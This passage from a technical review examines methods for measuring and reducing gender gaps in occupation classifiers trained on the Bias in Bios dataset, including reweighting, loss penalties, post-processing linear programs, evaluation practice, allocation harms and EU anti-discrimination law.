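Maity and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the training biographies. Let $N$ be the number of biographies, $N_y$ the number in occupation $y$, $N_y^g$ the number of those that belong to gender $g$, and $K$ the number of occupations. The weights for one biography are

$$w_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad w_{\text{gender}} = \frac{N_y}{2\,N_y^g\,N}, \qquad w_{\text{both}} = \frac{1}{2\,K\,N_y^g}.$$

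The first weights all biographies equally. The second gives women and men the same total weight within each occupation, and the third also gives every occupation the same total weight. Their effect is easiest to see in the largest and smallest occupations in Bias in Bios. Each cell below shows a group's share of the total weight.

| Weighting | Women rappers | Men rappers | Women professors | Men professors |
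|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.03% | 0.32% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| By gender | 0.18% | 0.18% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| By gender and occupation | 1.79% | 1.79% | 1.79% | 1.79% |

Large accuracy gaps between women and men remained under all three schemes. Weighting by gender removed the gap for nurses but only reduced the gaps for DJs and models. Balancing the occupations as well hardly changed the gender gaps, but it helped with occupations that the classifier recognised badly for both genders. The classifier largely stopped mistaking interior designers for architects and mistook paralegals for attorneys less often.

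Balancing can also introduce errors in the larger occupation. In the earlier example, there are 20 attorneys for every paralegal, and two of the 20 have biographies that would suit either job, so "attorney" is the better guess for such a biography. If both occupations have the same total weight, one paralegal counts as much as 20 attorneys, so "paralegal" becomes the better guess. The classifier then gets the paralegal right and two attorneys wrong, which raises average per-class accuracy but lowers overall accuracy.

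Weighting by gender requires gender labels for the classifier's training data but not for the people it later classifies. It more than halved the RMS TPR gap in *Balancing the Scales*. But it doesn't constrain any cell of the confusion matrix, so if women surgeons' biographies read more like those of dentists, the classifier will still tend to classify these women as dentists.

The weights also don't change the vectors the classifier uses. In experiments on images, Maity and colleagues tried to improve the vectors directly with boosted contrastive learning, which needs no group labels. For automobiles, it reduced the accuracy lost to poor vectors from at least 7.9 points to 5.3. They did not try it on biographies.

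### Penalising gaps during training

A classifier normally learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. A developer can add a second term that grows with the gender gap:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on equality and less on accuracy.

Romanov and colleagues designed two penalties that don't need gender labels. Employers may not have such labels, and anti-discrimination law may limit their use even for reducing bias. The penalties instead represent each person by the average of the word embeddings for their first and last names. These averages carry some information about gender and race. When the researchers sorted them into 12 clusters, two clusters contained mostly women's names and one mostly men's.

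For each occupation, the cluster penalty averages the probability that the classifier gives to the correct occupation in each of these clusters, then adds up the squared differences between the averages. The covariance penalty measures how strongly the probability of the correct occupation varies with the name vector, without clustering. Only the penalties use the names, so the trained classifier doesn't need them.

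This table shows the results for $\lambda = 2$ on full and scrubbed biographies, in percentage points.

| Biographies | Penalty | Average TPR | RMS gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 78.8 | 17.3 | 51.1 |
| Full | Cluster | 78.1 | 16.5 | 48.6 |
| Full | Covariance | 77.9 | 16.9 | 51.2 |
| Scrubbed | None | 78.5 | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| Scrubbed | Cluster | 77.8 | 11.2 | 39.5 |
| Scrubbed | Covariance | 77.5 | 10.8 | 38.7 |

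The penalties lowered average TPR by less than 1.1 points, but they reduced the RMS gap only a little. Deleting names and pronouns reduced it nearly eight times as much as the better penalty did on full biographies, and lowered accuracy less.

The penalties worked much better on census data, where the classifier had to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The covariance penalty cut the RMS gap from 29.9 to 16.3 points and reduced the average TPR by only half a point. With $\lambda = 6$, the gap was 4.6 points, but the average TPR fell by about 7%. Removing the gap lowered the average TPR to 50%, no better than guessing between two classes.

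Romanov and colleagues suggest that the biographies were harder because the classifier had more than 11,000 weights for each occupation, one per word. With so many weights, it could satisfy the penalty on the training biographies without learning anything that carried over to new ones. For the cluster penalty with $\lambda = 2$, the RMS gap was 5 points on the training data, less than half the gap on the test data.

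Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023), in *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, used gender labels and applied a penalty to only selected occupations. They first trained an ordinary RoBERTa classifier and looked for TPR gaps of more than 10 points. They then retrained it with a penalty for surgeon, where the gap favoured men, and model, where it favoured women. They left out other occupations with large gaps because these had too few people of one gender.

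For surgeons, the penalty compares the probabilities of "surgeon" that the classifier gives to women surgeons with those it gives to men surgeons:

$$\int_0^1 \left(Q_{\text{women}}(t) - Q_{\text{men}}(t)\right)^2 dt.$$

Here $Q_{\text{women}}(t)$ is the probability below which a share $t$ of the women fall. The formula matches the lowest-scoring women with the lowest-scoring men, the middle with the middle, and so on, and averages the squared differences. It comes from optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. A penalty that compared only averages could miss a case where the women's probabilities were either very high or very low and the men's were all moderate.

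The penalty almost halved the gender gap for models, which neutralising names and pronouns had barely changed. For surgeons, neutralising the text had already narrowed the gap a lot, and the penalty narrowed it further. The classifier trained with the penalty was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one but clearly more accurate than the one trained on neutralised text. Training took about 70 hours instead of 36, partly because every step needs extra predictions for women and men in the penalised occupations.

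Even a penalty of zero wouldn't guarantee equal TPRs, because a label depends on which occupation gets the highest probability. Suppose the classifier gives a female surgeon and a male surgeon the same probability, 0.45, for "surgeon", so the penalty treats them as equal. If she gets 0.50 for "physician" and he gets only 0.20 for "physician", his next most likely occupation, the classifier labels him correctly but not her.

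### Changing the labels afterwards

Some developers can't retrain the classifier, for instance because they bought it from another company. Putzel and Lee correct such a classifier using only the true occupation, predicted occupation and gender of each person in a sample.

From these, they calculate the two gender-conditional confusion matrices, $C_{\text{women}}$ and $C_{\text{men}}$. The unknowns are two further matrices, $P_{\text{women}}$ and $P_{\text{men}}$. The cell $P_g(m,k)$ is the probability that the correction gives the new label $k$ to someone of gender $g$ whose original label was $m$. The corrected confusion matrix is then

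$$C'_g(l,k) = \sum_{m} C_g(l,m)\, P_g(m,k).$$

With 28 occupations, there are 1,568 unknown probabilities. They must not be negative, and each row must sum to 1. The corrected matrices for women and men must also match, either in every cell (multi-class Equalized Odds) or only on the diagonal (diagonal equality). Among all the solutions that satisfy the constraints, the method looks for the one with the fewest errors:

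$$\text{minimise} \quad \sum_{g}\sum_{l} P(Y=l,\, G=g)\,\left[1 - C'_g(l,l)\right].$$

Because the unknowns are never multiplied together, this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve exactly.

An invented classifier that separates surgeons from physicians shows what the solution can look like.

| | Surgeons labelled "surgeon" | Physicians labelled "surgeon" |
|---|---|---|
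| Women | 60% | 10% |
| Men, before correction | 80% | 10% |
| Men, after correction | 60% | 10% |

If 30% of each gender are surgeons, the best solution leaves the women's labels unchanged and changes 26% of men's "surgeon" labels to "physician" and 3% of their "physician" labels to "surgeon". The two confusion matrices then match exactly, but the error rate for men rises from 13% to 19% and no woman is better off. The method can't do better here because it uses only the labels, which don't show which of the women labelled "physician" are really surgeons.

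The correction must also draw each new label at random, so two men with identical biographies can get different labels. A man labelled "surgeon" keeps that label with a probability of 74%. If the software always chose the more probable option, every man would keep his original label and the correction would have no effect. The software also needs each person's gender to label them, because the probabilities differ for women and men.

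The program can also make a classifier useless for some occupations. Suppose only 13% of each gender are surgeons. The corrected classifier above would be wrong about 13.9% of people. A classifier that calls everyone a physician would also satisfy Equalized Odds and would be wrong about only 13%. The program would therefore produce a classifier that never predicts "surgeon", although the original classifier was wrong about only 11.3% of the men.

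This is probably why the corrected classifiers in Putzel and Lee's simulations stopped predicting at least one outcome in 30% of runs with this unweighted loss, compared with 0.2% with a weighted one. They expect the problem to get worse with more classes. The weighted loss divides each term of the sum by $P(Y=l, G=g)$. In the example, the average per-class accuracy is 75% for the classifier that still predicts "surgeon" and 50% for the one that doesn't, so with the weighted loss the program would keep the label.

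The weighted loss lowered overall accuracy. The researchers fitted a regression to the results of 936 corrections, each on a simulated dataset of 1,000 people. In the version with three groups, the weighted loss reduced overall accuracy by 0.11 relative to the unweighted loss but raised average per-class accuracy by 0.12. Accuracy also fell more when the original classifier was more unequal. Requiring every cell to match reduced accuracy about as much as requiring only the diagonals to match. The difference could be larger with 28 occupations, because the errors can differ in many more ways.

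### Correcting predictions without asking for gender

A classifier's probabilities contain more information than its labels. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, use the probabilities in a method called LinearPost, which doesn't require anyone's gender at prediction time.

The first step is to train a model that estimates, from the text $x$, the probability $q(g,l \mid x)$ that its subject has gender $g$ and occupation $l$. With two genders and 28 occupations, there are 56 such combinations. Adding the probabilities for women and men gives the ordinary probability of each occupation, $p(m \mid x)$. The corrected classifier chooses the label $m$ with the highest value of

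$$p(m \mid x) + \sum_{g,l} b_m(g,l)\; q(g,l \mid x).$$

The numbers $b_m(g,l)$ are bonuses (or penalties, if negative), which another linear program calculates from a sample of biographies.

Suppose the ordinary classifier misses women surgeons too often. The correction might set the bonus for the label "surgeon" at 0.20 for women surgeons and −0.035 for men surgeons, with no other bonuses. It could then treat two biographies, each with a probability of 0.45 for "surgeon" and 0.50 for "physician", as follows.

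| Biography | Probability of "woman and surgeon" | Probability of "man and surgeon" | Corrected score for "surgeon" | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads like a woman's | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.53 | Surgeon |
| Reads like a man's | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Physician |

Unlike Putzel and Lee's method, this one can help the women who were close to getting the right label. Its only randomness is a tiny amount of noise to break ties. But the bonus depends on how the text reads, so a woman surgeon whose biography reads like a man's gets almost none. Romanov and colleagues raise the same concern about methods that infer gender from names, which may fail to help a woman called Alex.

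Diagonal equality needs 56 bonuses, two for each label. Equalized Odds needs 1,568, since each of the 28 labels needs one for every combination of gender and true occupation. Xian and Zhao tested both criteria on all 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, using a BERT model and 55,080 biographies to calculate the bonuses. The linear program took 41 seconds for diagonal equality and about 47 minutes for Equalized Odds. A competing method, FairProjection, ran out of memory on Equalized Odds.

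In plots of accuracy against disparity for a range of tolerances, LinearPost generally reached lower disparities than adversarial training on problems with many classes. Adversarial training teaches a model to make predictions from which a second model can't recover gender. It sometimes kept more accuracy when the required equality was modest. LinearPost's accuracy dropped faster as the tolerance approached zero.

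The disparities in these plots look small partly because of how the researchers measure them. For Equalized Odds on biographies, they take the root mean square over all 784 cells, most of which are close to zero. If women surgeons were called dentists 10 percentage points more often than men surgeons and physicians 10 percentage points less often, with no other differences, the result would be only 0.005. A value on this scale isn't comparable with an RMS TPR gap, which covers only the 28 diagonal cells.

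A strict tolerance in the linear program also doesn't guarantee the same equality for new people. One reason is that the bonuses partly fit chance patterns in the sample. Another is that the model may estimate the 56 probabilities badly. Xian and Zhao prove that these estimates have to be calibrated but not perfect. For example, if the model gives many texts a 40% probability of "woman and surgeon", about 40% of them should be about women surgeons. The exact condition is stricter, because this must also hold among texts with similar predictions for the other combinations of gender and occupation. In their experiments, calibrating the model first often, but not always, improved equality or accuracy. Giving the model people's actual gender also tended to help.

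Zhang and colleagues developed two related methods under the name OptFair, in a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference. Both use gender labels in training but not at prediction time, and both can enforce Equalized Odds. One version corrects a finished model in much the same way as LinearPost. The other changes the training itself by alternating between two steps:

1. Train the model for a while with a loss that depends on each person's gender and true occupation.
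2. Measure the remaining disparities and adjust the loss to discourage the errors that are too common for one gender.

If the model called women surgeons dentists too often, for instance, the next round would make that particular error more costly.

The researchers did not test OptFair on biographies. They used two datasets on income, one on Brazilian exam scores and one of celebrity photographs. The photographs provide the best evidence of how well the methods work with many classes, because the researchers combined attributes such as smiling and hair colour to create more classes and groups. They set the tolerance for Equalized Odds at 0.05 throughout.

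| Groups and classes | Ordinary model: accuracy, disparity | OptFair in training | OptFair afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups, 4 classes | 75.8%, 0.146 | 75.2%, 0.059 | 75.2%, 0.056 |
| 4 groups, 8 classes | 63.5%, 0.437 | 58.5%, 0.091 | 60.9%, 0.083 |
| 8 groups, 16 classes | 56.3%, 0.714 | 48.9%, 0.348 | 46.4%, 0.260 |

With 4 classes, reaching near-equality lowered accuracy by about half a point. With 16 classes, accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points and the disparity was still at least five times the tolerance. Bias in Bios has more classes than any of these tests but only two groups, so its results are hard to predict.

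Enforcing Equalized Odds sometimes raised accuracy on one of the income datasets, especially with training-time methods. Combining the two versions of OptFair generally gave results between those of each version alone, so a developer can't expect their benefits to add up.

In principle, OptFair's classifiers also use randomness to choose labels. When the researchers always chose the most probable label instead, accuracy changed by less than 1 point and disparity by at most about 0.01. They tested this only for demographic parity, but the result suggests that developers who object to random labels could avoid them with little change in accuracy or disparity.

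### When equal accuracy leaves the errors unequal

The methods also differ in which parts of the confusion matrix they can equalise.

| Method | Gender needed in training or correction data | Gender needed at prediction | Cells it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by gender | Yes | No | None directly |
| Name penalties | No (uses names) | No | Diagonal |
| Optimal-transport penalty | Yes | No | Diagonal, for chosen occupations |
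| Putzel and Lee's linear program | Yes | Yes | Diagonal or all |
| LinearPost | Yes | No | Diagonal or all |
| OptFair | Yes | No | Diagonal or all |

Both kinds of penalty use only the probability of the correct occupation, so they do not account for how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the wrong ones. In an invented example, a classifier correctly identifies 70% of male surgeons and 60% of female surgeons, and the developer closes the gap by making it identify more of the women.

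| Surgeons | Predicted surgeon | Predicted physician | Predicted dentist | Row total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Women, before | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Women, correction A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Women, correction B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Both corrections reduce the TPR gap to zero. Correction A gives the right label to women who were called physicians, but the classifier still calls women surgeons dentists three times as often as it does men surgeons, and the row total variation doesn't change. Correction B gives the right label to some of the women who were called dentists, which halves the row total variation.

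A diagonal method does not favor B over A, and A may well be easier to achieve. If the classifier was almost undecided between "surgeon" and "physician" for some women, a small increase in their "surgeon" score would be enough to change their label. Changing the label of an oral surgeon whose biography is full of dental terms might take a much larger increase.

Such remaining disparities occur in real data, for example among the surgeons in the study by Maity and colleagues. A developer who corrected only occupations whose TPR gap exceeded a threshold, as Jourdan and colleagues did, would have left those surgeons out.

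Targeting every cell avoids this problem, but the developer then has to estimate hundreds of small error rates, many from very few people. As a compromise, the developer can target the diagonal plus a few errors that would do the most harm, such as surgeons labelled as dentists. Xian and Zhao's framework allows this because it accepts any list of labels and groups to compare.

### Checking the result on new people

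A corrected classifier looks better on the data used to correct it than on new data, as the 5-point training gap of Romanov and colleagues shows. A developer therefore needs at least three separate sets of biographies: one to train the model, one to calculate the correction and one to test it. Xian and Zhao split Bias in Bios into 56%, 14% and 30% for these purposes. The developer should also use only the first two sets to choose settings such as the size of $\lambda$. If a developer tries ten values and reports the one with the smallest gap on the test set, that gap may be small by chance, particularly when the test set has only a few dozen women rappers.

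The test should compare the old and new classifiers on the same people, which makes it much more sensitive. Suppose a test set has 493 women surgeons, and the correction fixes the labels of 30 but gives a wrong label to 10 who previously had the right one. Their TPR rises by 20/493, or 4.1 points. Because the result changed for only 40 women, the standard error of this increase is about 1.3 points. If the developer had tested the classifiers on separate samples of the same size, the standard error would have been about 3 points, and the improvement could easily have been due to chance. For other summaries, such as row total variation, the developer can bootstrap the people and recalculate both classifiers' matrices in each resample.

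Several things are worth comparing before and after the correction:

- Overall accuracy, and the TPR for each gender in each occupation. These show whether a gap closed because women did better or because men did worse.
- The full difference matrix, including occupations that the correction didn't target. Jourdan and colleagues compared these matrices to make sure that fixing two occupations had not created disparities elsewhere.
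- The number of people who get each label, in case the classifier has stopped predicting an occupation.

If the corrected classifier draws labels at random, a single set of draws adds noise. The developer can avoid this by adding up the probabilities of each label instead of counting the labels drawn. For Putzel and Lee's method, this means multiplying the confusion matrices from the test set by the probabilities the program found.

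A correction also applies only to the classifier and conditions the developer calculated it for. If a company later adjusts the classifier to return more surgeons, for example, the bonuses in LinearPost may no longer produce equal error rates. Xian and Zhao note that the developer then has to recalculate the bonuses, and the new version needs its own test.

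## From unequal errors to unequal opportunities

A developer can narrow the gaps in a difference matrix without knowing whether those gaps have kept anyone from getting a job, because the matrix is the same however the labels are used. A woman surgeon labelled "physician" loses a chance of being hired if a recruiter relies on the label. If a health ministry uses the same labels to estimate how many surgeons work in each region, the estimate is wrong but she loses no opportunity.

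### What happens after the classifier assigns a label

To find out whether unequal errors cause allocation harm, an auditor has to trace how the label affects a decision. The auditor needs to know who uses the label, how many people that user will choose, and whether the software ranks people or only sorts them into occupations. Error weights can represent how much harm a wrong label does, but the auditor can set them only after learning what the label leads to.

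An invented example shows how much ranking can matter. Two classifiers each read the biographies of 100 female and 100 male surgeons and score each biography by the probability they give to "surgeon".

| | Women labelled "surgeon" | Men labelled "surgeon" | Women scoring above 0.9 | Men scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 80 | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| Classifier B | 60 | 80 | 25 | 25 |

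If the recruiter contacts everyone with the label, classifier A treats women and men equally and classifier B leaves out 20 more women than men. But if she has time to contact only the 50 people with the highest scores, she contacts 40 men and 10 women using A, and 25 of each using B. Classifier A does more harm in this case, even though its TPR gap is zero.

Ranking surgeons by this score would be a poor way to hire, because it measures the classifier's confidence that someone is a surgeon, not how skilled they are. Search software that lists the "best matches" first may still rank candidates this way.

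Which gender is worse off can also depend on which decision an auditor looks at. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) gave language models 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, yet most of the models recommended lower pay for women. The pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar across all industries, and 11 cents in the worst case (one model, in consulting). An audit of hiring alone would have missed this gap. The work comes from a 2024 thesis and covers models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

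### Do bias measures predict who gets chosen?

*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) tests whether common bias measures predict unequal outcomes when places are limited. It points out that earlier studies of gender bias in occupation classification, including those by De-Arteaga and colleagues and Romanov and colleagues, used a task separate from any real allocation of jobs.

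Their experiment tested ten open language models, with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters, on two tasks. In the first, the models judged whether résumés suited one of four real job listings. GPT-3.5 wrote six résumés for each job, with high, medium or low chances of success. Each pool had eight candidates, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, with names to match. In the second task, the models graded English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries.

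The researchers ranked each pool by the models' scores, selected the top few candidates, and repeated this many times. They then measured the gap between groups in the share of all candidates selected, and the same gap among qualified candidates only. They checked how well four measures, calculated from the scores or the ranking, correlated with these two gaps. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

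| Measure | Résumés, all candidates | Résumés, qualified only | Essays, all candidates | Essays, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the earth mover's distance measure how far apart two groups' score distributions are. The rank-biserial correlation compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the model scores the first group's candidate higher, minus the share in which it scores the second group's candidate higher. If women are the first group, and the model scores the woman higher in 40% of pairs and the man higher in 60%, the result is −0.20.

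The difference in average scores was almost useless for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the résumé scores were very lopsided, with extreme outliers, while the essay scores were more balanced. If a model gives every man 0.991 and every woman 0.990, the averages differ by only 0.001, but every man ranks above every woman.

The usual measures also often misranked the ten models by fairness on the résumé task, placing models with larger gaps in selection above models with smaller ones.

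These results are limited evidence about occupation classifiers. The outcomes were simulated selections, not hires, and the researchers did not test a TPR gap calculated from predicted occupations. The rank-biserial correlation also succeeds partly because it uses the same ranking that determines who gets selected. Still, the study supports the general point that a measure should match how people will use the predictions.

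Error rates can also be a useful early warning, because an auditor can calculate them before anyone uses the classifier, without data on vacancies or hires. If a recruiter contacts everyone with the label "surgeon", the TPR is the share of surgeons she contacts, so a TPR gap measures the unequal outcome directly. The essay results also show that even a simple average can work well under some conditions.

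A large gap is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a small gap doesn't show that the classifier is safe to use for ranking. If the classifier produces scores, the auditor can do a simple check by ranking the actual surgeons by their "surgeon" scores and counting the women and men in the top 10, 50 and 200. A fuller simulation would also include people from other occupations who score high enough to take some of those places.

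### When each round of predictions feeds the next

Women make up 14.6% of surgeons but would make up 11.6% of those correctly identified by the bag-of-words classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues. The researchers also used their recurrent network to simulate ten rounds of such losses, in which only the people it labelled correctly in one round were candidates in the next.

They expected the TPR gap to change as the share of women changed. To estimate by how much, they fitted a straight line to the gaps at different shares of women, and used it to predict the gap in each round. With $\pi_t$ for the share of women in round $t$, the simulation works as follows:

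$$t_w - t_m = \beta_1 \pi_t + \beta_0, \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \frac{\pi_t\, t_w}{\pi_t\, t_w + (1-\pi_t)\, t_m}.$$

The paper's formula adds the gap where its definitions require subtracting it, which looks like a misprint. A gap of −0.2 could mean TPRs of 0.6 for women and 0.8 for men, or 0.7 and 0.9, so the researchers plotted a range of results for each starting point, and the imbalances grew over time.

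If the bag-of-words classifier's TPRs for surgeons stayed at 54.5% for women and 71% for men, and only correctly classified surgeons continued to the next round, women's share would fall from 14.6% to 7.2% after three rounds and 1.2% after ten. But of 10,000 initial surgeons, only about 278 men and 3 women would remain after ten rounds.

The simulation makes strong assumptions. The pool shrinks because nobody new enters and nobody the classifier misses returns. The simulation also assumes that the classifier makes new mistakes about the survivors in every round. In practice, the same classifier would give an unchanged biography the same label, so it would correctly label everyone who had passed the first round, and women's share would stay at 11.6%. For the losses to build up, people would have to encounter different classifiers, or developers would have to retrain the classifier on the results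 of earlier rounds.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest a slower effect, in which today's job offers change an occupation's future gender balance. The size of this effect depends on where new candidates come from. Suppose 10% of surgeons leave each year, and hospitals replace them from the surgeons whom the classifier correctly identifies. If women always make up 14.6% of the candidates, they will make up 11.6% of the recruits, and their share of the profession will gradually fall to 11.6% and stay there. If the share of women among candidates instead falls along with their share of the profession, both shares will keep falling towards zero. The simulation is good evidence that small losses can accumulate, but it can't predict how quickly they would accumulate in a real labour market.

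### What equal matrices leave unchanged

If the confusion matrices for women and men were identical, the classifier would not change women's share of surgeons. Women would still be 14.6% of the surgeons a recruiter correctly finds.

Equalized Odds takes people's true occupations as given. Suppose some women wanted to become surgeons, but hospitals refused to train them and they became physicians instead. A perfect classifier would label them physicians. Grazioso and colleagues warn that such a criterion can perpetuate bias already present in the true labels.

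Whether it is wrong to use a classifier that preserves or worsens an imbalance depends partly on how the imbalance arose. De-Arteaga and colleagues draw on compounding injustice, the idea in political philosophy that people have a moral duty to avoid harming others through actions that are informed by an earlier injustice and would make it worse. By this argument, a lower TPR for women surgeons is especially objectionable if discrimination is why there are so few of them. The biographies don't show whether it is, because they record only what job each person has.

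Equal matrices can also hide unequal treatment among women. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social norm bias, in which a classifier favours people whose biographies fit the gender norms of an occupation. They measured it in three steps:

1. They trained a model to tell biographies with "she" from biographies with "he", after removing pronouns and names. The probability it gives to "she" is a score for how closely a biography follows feminine norms in the dataset.
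2. Among the women in each occupation, they correlated this score with the probability that the occupation classifier gave to the correct occupation. A negative result for surgeons would mean that the classifier is more confident about women whose biographies read more like men's.
3. They correlated the 28 results with the share of women in each occupation. A high value means that the classifier tends to favour masculine writing in occupations with mostly men and feminine writing in those with mostly women.

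To check the first step, they compared the model's weights for individual words with people's gender ratings of 600 words. The correlation was 0.68, so the score reflects familiar ideas about gender.

However, some of the words may simply describe the work. "Computer" is slightly masculine in this dataset, but it is reasonable for a classifier to use it to recognise software engineers. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis after removing words that were unusually common for both women and men in an occupation.

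| Classifier and fairness method | RMS TPR gap (points) | Norm correlation | Norm correlation without occupation words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, adjusted after training | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word embeddings, adjusted after training | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| BERT, adjusted after training | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Bag of words, adversarial training | 14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings, adversarial training | 15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

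The first three classifiers have no TPR gaps, but the two simpler ones still strongly favour women who fit the norms of their occupation. Adversarial training weakens this pattern but leaves large TPR gaps. A developer who chooses a method by its TPR gaps alone would therefore pick the one that does nothing about social norm bias.

The evidence is weaker for BERT, the most advanced of the three models. Its correlation was already lower and disappeared without the occupation words. That could mean BERT relies mainly on relevant differences in people's work. But the models that produced the stricter scores could identify gender only 61% of the time on average, so they may have missed subtler patterns.

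The correlations also don't show how many women are affected. A value of 0.85 means the pattern is consistent across occupations, but the effect within each one could still be small. An auditor could measure the harm more directly by dividing the women surgeons into those with more and less feminine biographies and comparing the two groups' TPRs.

### Equal error rates or equal precision

An auditor who wants equal treatment also has to choose which measure to equalise. A recruiter reading a list of predicted surgeons might care more about equal precision, the share of people on the list who are surgeons, than about equal error rates. When the proportion of surgeons differs between women and men, a classifier that makes mistakes generally can't equalise both.

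In the earlier example with 200 women and 200 men, equal error rates made the label "surgeon" less reliable for women. The last row of this table shows what could happen if the developer required women to have a higher score to get the label.

| | Surgeons correctly labelled | Physicians labelled "surgeon" | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75 of 100 (75%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 75 of 80 (94%) |
| Women, equal error rates | 30 of 40 (75%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 30 of 38 (79%) |
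| Women, equal precision | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 1 of 160 (0.6%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |

The label is now equally reliable for both genders, but the classifier finds only half as many women surgeons as before. The conflict follows from the formula for precision. If $b$ is a group's base rate of surgeons, $t$ its TPR and $f$ its false positive rate, then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{t}{f}.$$

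If $t$ and $f$ are the same for women and men but $b$ differs, precision must differ too. To make precision equal, the developer has to make $t/f$ unequal. In the example, this ratio is 15 for men and has to be 60 for women.

This conflict is best known from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. According to Grazioso and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer answered that a given score predicted reoffending equally well in both groups, and both claims can be true.

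Grazioso and colleagues prove that the conflict extends to any number of classes, if "equal precision" means that, among people with the same predicted label, the probability of each true occupation doesn't depend on gender. The proof assumes that base rates differ and that there is at least one label that people from every true occupation sometimes get, so it doesn't apply to a perfect classifier. "Professor" might be such a label in Bias in Bios, since professors work in so many fields.

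Error rates seem a better starting point than precision for allocation harm, because they measure how often the classifier fails to label surgeons of each gender as surgeons. But low precision can also reduce women's opportunities. If recruiters notice that a fifth of the women on their lists aren't surgeons, they may doubt the label for women and contact fewer of them. An audit can report both error rates and precision, even though a developer usually can't equalise both across genders.

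### What EU law asks

The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006), on equal treatment of women and men at work, prohibits indirect discrimination in recruitment and selection. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice "would put persons of one sex at a particular disadvantage", unless the practice has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. EU law doesn't require equal confusion matrices for women and men.

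Running every biography through the same classifier is an apparently neutral practice. A TPR gap could help show that it disadvantages women, but a court would also want to know how the label affected their access to jobs. The employer could then try to justify the practice. Saving recruiters' time is probably a legitimate aim, but it would be harder to argue that a classifier with large gaps was necessary if another was just as accurate with smaller ones. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, for instance, removing names and pronouns narrowed the gaps with little effect on overall accuracy.

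Grazioso and colleagues stress that a statistical disparity is not in itself discrimination. But it may help establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. They also note that the word "would" in the definition allows an assessment before any harm has occurred, which gives error rates a legal role as an early warning.

The EU AI Act adds duties for companies that provide high-risk systems. They must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations" (quoted in Davenport, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). That covers the kind of feedback in the simulation, but the Act prescribes no fairness metric.

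Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Systems on the market by then are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

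Whether an occupation classifier counts as high-risk depends on its use. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include tools that search professional websites and shortlist candidates. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system can still count as high-risk when a human makes the final decision, if its output heavily influences which candidates advance.

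The European Commission treats a system as exempt from the high-risk rules if it only organises information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search. It considers this a narrow procedural task with no material impact on selection. That reasoning is doubtful if recruiters search by occupations that the system assigns, because its errors then keep people out of the results.
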